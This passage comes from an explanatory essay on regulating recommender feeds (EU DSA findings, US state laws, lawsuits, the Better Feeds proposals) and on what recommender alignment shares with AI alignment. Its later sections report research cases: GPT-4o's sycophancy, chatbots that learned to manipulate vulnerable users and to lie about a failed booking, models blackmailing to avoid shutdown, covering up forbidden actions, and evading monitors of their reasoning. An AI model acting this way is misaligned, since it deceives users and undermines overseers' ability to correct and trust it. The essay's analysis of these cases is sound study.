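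Articles 34 and 35 regulate more of the ranking itself. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing features such as infinite scroll. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

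On November 6, 2026, the European Commission turned to TikTok's "For You" algorithm itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the system recommends. It preliminarily found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed this "rabbit hole" effect nor done enough to prevent it.

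The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It also wants easier-to-use controls and regular tests of the algorithm. This comes close to telling a company which terms its scoring formula may contain. TikTok calls the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate and can still respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

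Dropping viewing time, a signal people give without deciding to, could help a viewer who keeps watching weight-loss videos but has asked for fewer. But many people never press a button, and the system would become worse at recognizing what they enjoy, so the Commission's demand for regular testing is important.

### Minors' feeds and addictive design in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. States have been more active. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* counts nearly a hundred state and federal bills on algorithmic systems since 2023. California and New York passed laws that limit the personal data platforms may use to recommend posts to minors. A 2024 Minnesota law instead requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement. It also requires them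 to disclose product experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects.

Many state laws have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But in late 2024, a federal district court let California's restrictions on minors' feeds take effect while blocking other parts of the law. Moehring and colleagues explain that the court distinguished between parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as content moderation, and functional parts, such as optimizing for time spent. The Supreme Court had earlier left open whether states could regulate algorithms that respond only to how users act online.

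If other courts adopt this distinction, a feed that only maximizes time spent will have weaker constitutional protection than one that promotes chosen values. American lawmakers could then restrict engagement ranking more easily than they could prescribe a replacement. Google, Meta and TikTok are still fighting such restrictions. In November 2026, they sued California over a law that bars platforms from giving users under 16 access to potentially "addictive features", according to Engadget.

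Lawsuits over harm face another obstacle, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In earlier cases, courts held that recommending terrorist content or drug advertisements did not make a platform their co-creator. But one appeals court allowed a case to proceed over the design of a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, and another held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from liability for recommending a dangerous challenge video. These rulings help explain why many plaintiffs now focus on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

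That approach has begun to cost the companies money. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). By the end of October, Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with the two teenagers in the next Los Angeles case, leaving Snap as the only remaining defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). About 9,800 personal injury cases are pending against the four largest companies, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

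The settlement with the states is much larger, at up to about $17 billion over ten years. Meta owes $5.3 billion of that only if YouTube and TikTok adopt equivalent safety features and make matching payments, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). A federal judge has approved the agreement. Florida rejected it as insufficient, and its attorney general said the payouts were far too small.

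The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), lists the main changes for users under 18. Besides the daily limit, Meta must block use between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes. It must also offer these users a non-personalized feed. These terms mostly limit when and how long teenagers use the apps. Teenagers who keep the personalized feed may still get a ranking that favors engagement, though for fewer hours a day.

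### What "Better Feeds" asks for

Moehring and colleagues wrote *Better Feeds* partly as an alternative to laws that ban personalization or require chronological feeds. They argue that chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly, and that personalization can serve users well if the system does not aim for short-term engagement. Their proposals would let each company work out what its users value but require it to show how it did so.

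Platforms would have to publish their ranking inputs and the weight given to each. To protect trade secrets, they could report only the quartile each weight falls into. This would hide a lot, since weights of 5 and 50 could fall in the same quartile. Platforms would also disclose how they measure long-term value and how they evaluate the teams that build the recommender. The team evaluations may be the most revealing, because a company can track thousands of metrics but rewards its staff for only a few.

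Users would get a choice of recommenders, at least one designed for long-term value. Minors would get that version by default. A company that did not know enough about what benefits minors in the long term would have to give them a non-personalized feed. Since personalization is valuable to platforms, this rule would give them a reason to find out. Moehring and colleagues recommend a long-term default for everybody in countries with fewer constitutional limits on regulation.

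The third proposal is that each year, a platform would keep a new holdout group of users on the current design and compare them with other users for at least 12 months. It would publish the results on retention, satisfaction, and harms or benefits such as changes in well-being. An independent auditor would check that the company maintained the old design properly, for example by retraining its models, because letting it deteriorate would make the new version look better than it was.

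Moehring and colleagues make an exception that lets a platform give both groups any change meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm. It would be hard to justify withholding protection from people with eating disorders for a year. But if both groups receive a safety change, comparing the groups can't show whether it worked, so a platform would need shorter, separate tests for the changes that matter most to vulnerable users.

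Lawmakers have taken up parts of the plan. The Knight-Georgetown Institute turned it into the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). According to the institute, Minnesota legislators introduced bills that include protective defaults, quarterly reporting of weights and long-term impact assessments. Another state bill, HB 171, contains similar rules on transparency and user choice. The institute welcomed it but noted that it lacked long-term defaults and holdout experiments.

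Companies have adopted less. X's release of its engagement weights in August 2026 went further than the proposed quarterly disclosure, but no major platform appears to have committed to publishing results from audited 12-month holdouts. Meta's settlement does require an independent auditor to assess whether the company's safety features for teenagers work. The auditor could ask for long experiments on those features, but the audit would not cover the rest of Meta's ranking.

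## What does this work share with the alignment of AI systems in general?

Companies that build chatbots face many of the same choices as platforms. They must decide which signals of success to use, how much weight to give each, and what to do when users approve of something that harms them. AI alignment covers chatbots and also agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision.

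### Four matching parts

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text and from examples of good answers, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

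| Recommender | Chatbot or agent | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula that adds up predicted actions | Weighted reward signals | A small change in the weights can change which behavior wins |
| Model that predicts survey answers | Reward model that predicts human ratings | The model learns the raters' mistakes too |
| Classifier for one problem, such as clickbait | Safety training on one kind of situation | Other problems remain |
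| Published ranking aims | Public description of how the model should behave | The system may not follow the document |

A platform applies its scoring formula to every request, so a change to the formula's weights takes effect at once. An AI developer applies comparable weights during training, so correcting a mistake in them usually means retraining the model or going back to an older version.

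The best-known document of the last kind is OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, reorganizes it around five values. The model should stay faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the bounds set by both. Faithfulness means more than literal obedience. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the person correct it.

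Users can also ask the model for a particular point of view, but the model should not choose one by predicting what they want to hear. Ranking by engagement relies on this kind of prediction.

X released its ranking weights in August 2026 with few reasons for them, while OpenAI gives reasons but does not publish the weights of its reward signals. OpenAI also says its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for hard cases. The list of 32 values for recommenders has the same problem.

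### Goodhart's law

In both fields, developers optimize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Both therefore face the problem described by Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In the mild form of this problem, the proxy exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.2 with what users value, about what one platform reported for its predicted survey answers, and both follow a bell curve. Of 100 items, the one with the highest proxy score will be about 2.5 standard deviations (SD) above average on the proxy, but only 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 SD above average in value. With 1,000 items, the figures are about 3.2 and 0.65. Choosing from more items still helps the user, but the gap between the top item's proxy score and its value widens.

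In the severe form, more optimization makes the result worse. When YouTube began to count watch time, some creators stretched their videos. With a chatbot, better answers may bring more approval at first. Once the answers are about as good as the developer can make them, the model can still gain approval by agreeing with the user, so approval, the proxy, keeps rising after the quality of the answers has started to fall.

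### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

This happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on the 25th made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

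The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody asks about a business plan. A balanced answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If the thumbs-up counts 0.4 times as much as the primary signal, the balanced answer scores higher overall, 1.00 to 0.96. If it counts 0.6 times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

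The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

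In its first statement on GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). YouTube and Facebook had already found that short tests of a ranking change can show the opposite of its long-term effect. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when its user tests look good.

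A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, more like a survey answer than watch time, so asking people for their opinion does not by itself prevent this failure. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its account does not separate the effect of this feedback from that of the other changes, which included better use of the model's memory of each user.

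### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored the same incentive further in simulation. A small open model from Meta, which had already had safety training, talked to simulated users played by other language models, who rated it positively or negatively. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process until its ratings stopped improving. They note that companies commonly train recommenders this way, either with simulated users or by repeatedly releasing a system and retraining it on the responses.

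Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence and who rated encouragement highly. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. In another scenario, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Negative ratings can therefore teach a model to hide problems as well as avoid them.

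The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize those users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background did not describe them as gullible.

Average results can hide such harm. If a chatbot or a feed lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by 0.5 SD and affected no one else, the average would fall by 0.01 SD, too little for even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to detect. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem with standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, on which the models that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model.

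Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the models' safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

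Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, and they designed their scenarios to reward manipulation. They saw similar behavior in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, still small by 2026 standards. Training over as many as ten steps of conversation was unstable and did not increase harm much compared with one or two steps. The experiments are good evidence that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not show how often it happens in commercial chatbots.

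### Where the two problems differ

A recommender can show only what somebody has already made, whereas a chatbot can write a new message for one person. Training a chatbot therefore searches a much larger range of behavior for whatever scores well, which leaves more room for the severe form of Goodhart's law. The limit on recommenders weakens over time because creators learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it.

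A recommender's harms also tend to be gradual and spread across many people. Watching a thousand dieting videos may be harmful even if watching one is not, and an angry post affects its readers' friends as well. The same ranking has to serve viewers, creators, advertisers and people who never open the app. An AI agent usually works for one user or company at a time, but it can do serious damage with a single action. In tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also mentions real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

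Capable models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of this, but the method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey, of Anthropic, says the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

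A model that only predicts clicks has no evident way to detect that it is in an experiment, so when a platform compares users with a holdout group, it measures the ranking people actually get. Long experiments can therefore settle questions about recommenders that similar tests of an AI agent might leave open, because the agent might detect the test and behave differently.

### Fixing one failure at a time

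Stray and colleagues argued in 2021 that platforms fix problems one at a time, which cannot keep up with the interests of billions of people in millions of communities. Anthropic faced a similar choice between case-by-case fixes and a more general approach after its Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

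Another dataset, in which a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, matched the best result of the direct approach with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of about 85 million. The resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its written account of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

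Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases resembling the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Narrow fixes are therefore riskier for general AI systems than for recommenders. If a platform trains a classifier to find clickbait and clickbait falls, it has solved the intended problem, and nobody will assume that bullying has fallen too. The blackmail test, by contrast, was supposed to reveal a broader fault in the model. Once developers train the model on similar cases, they can no longer infer much from a good score about the rest of its behavior.

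Explaining the reasons for good behavior helped in Anthropic's experiments but has not solved the problem. Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Could aligning recommenders solve 1 to 10% of the general problem?

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued for recommender alignment largely because of its benefits for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They thought it plausible that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment. They combined this with an estimate by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI safety, then about $10 million a year, would reduce AI risk by about 1%. This gave them a reduction in AI risk of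 0.01 to 0.1%.

Vendrov added a note expressing very low confidence that the numbers meant anything, and the two could imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%. Nobody can measure a fraction of the alignment problem, but the claim rested on five specific areas of overlap, which can be compared with later events.

| Shared problem | Why recommenders might help | A later development |
|---|---|---|
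| Resisting deliberate manipulation | Intelligence agencies and marketers attack them constantly | X added defenses against coordinated raters to Community Notes |
| Learning values from language | Words carry more information than clicks | General-purpose language models now rate posts for experimental feeds |
| Learning from limited human feedback | Users supply huge amounts of it, of varying quality | Kuaishou borrowed a training objective from language models |
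| Communication in both directions | Many users would try new interfaces | Threads and Facebook accept requests in plain language |
| Understanding human judgment | Platforms record billions of real decisions | OpenAI relied too much on short-term approval in 2025 |

Most of the methods in the table came to recommenders from general AI. In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues also suggested borrowing ideas from general AI, such as inverse reward design, which treats the objective a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as the final goal.

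Recommender research has given the wider field mainly descriptions of what can go wrong, rather than techniques for preventing it. Micah Carroll worked on preference shift in recommenders before jointly leading the experiments on manipulative chatbots. Both fields have also developed ways to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not, though it chose which ones to make. The 2021 paper had recommended that platforms involve their users in a similar way.

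On this evidence, 10% looks much too high. The lower end of the range is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI would have benefited in 2025 from knowing more about how people's approval can mislead. But that knowledge was already available from platforms' experience, and the company made the mistake anyway.

#### Is the resemblance too loose?

Some readers of the 2019 essay doubted that the connection was useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that people who mainly want to align AGI should work on whatever helps most with that, which he expected would not be recommenders. He thought the skills overlap enough that few people would be better suited to working on recommenders than on AGI alignment directly. He also thought the evidence that recommenders cause harm was weak. A 2021 update to the essay accepted that the evidence was weak but said that the main argument did not depend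 on it.

Part of the disagreement was about whether recommenders plan. A defender of the essay replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can take complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah thought most such systems just repeat what has worked before. Simulated recommenders have since learned multi-stage strategies. But Pinterest's published methods look only a short way ahead, so Shah's description seems closer to the recommenders in use.

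Another commenter thought recommenders might be harder to align than AGI, because people have to get the objective right without an advanced AI to help them, while creators keep adapting to changes. On this view, working on recommenders is good practice for persuading companies to adopt aligned systems. The history of laws and lawsuits supports that idea better than it supports the hope that the two fields will share techniques.

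#### The essay's own warnings

Vendrov and Nixon also described how their proposal could backfire. If people found their feeds empathetic and transparent, they might trust AI with more decisions. If the methods behind those feeds then failed on more capable systems, the earlier success would have increased the danger. A commenter added that if the industry adopted a method that works only for weak systems, researchers might put less effort into one that could work for stronger ones.

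The two authors' other concerns were dual use, since a control that can reduce anger can also increase it, and partial alignment, which might produce failures that are worse and harder to detect. Williams and colleagues' results make the concern about partial alignment more convincing, because extra safety training improved their models' test scores but left most of the harmful behavior in place.

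### Aligning companies along with their systems

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also connects the two fields. It argues that an AI system can do what its operator wants and still harm society if the operator's goals are wrong, so researchers should align AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time. Its authors include Vendrov, Lowe and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had earlier studied manipulation by recommenders.

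Their main example is a recommender. A user wants meaningful connection, but the ranking system records engagement, the company sees daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. At each level, more of what the user wanted is lost.

Edelman and colleagues trace part of this to how designers represent values. Engagement ranking and much chatbot training treat values as preferences, which do not distinguish a considered choice from an addiction. Documents such as the Model Spec state values in words, but words like "helpful" can be too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a helpful system might provide them, refuse, or only explain the concepts.

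Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another without choosing the values themselves. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when deciding, so that they move from slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice" to considerations such as kindness or support. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

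Their criticism of written values now looks somewhat too strong. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Ordinary text can evidently affect a model's behavior in situations the text does not describe, even if not reliably.

Their account of institutions closely fits Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, which reduced a wish for connection to points for comments and reshares. But a better model of users' values might not have changed Zuckerberg's decision on harmful reshares, because Facebook already knew about the harm.
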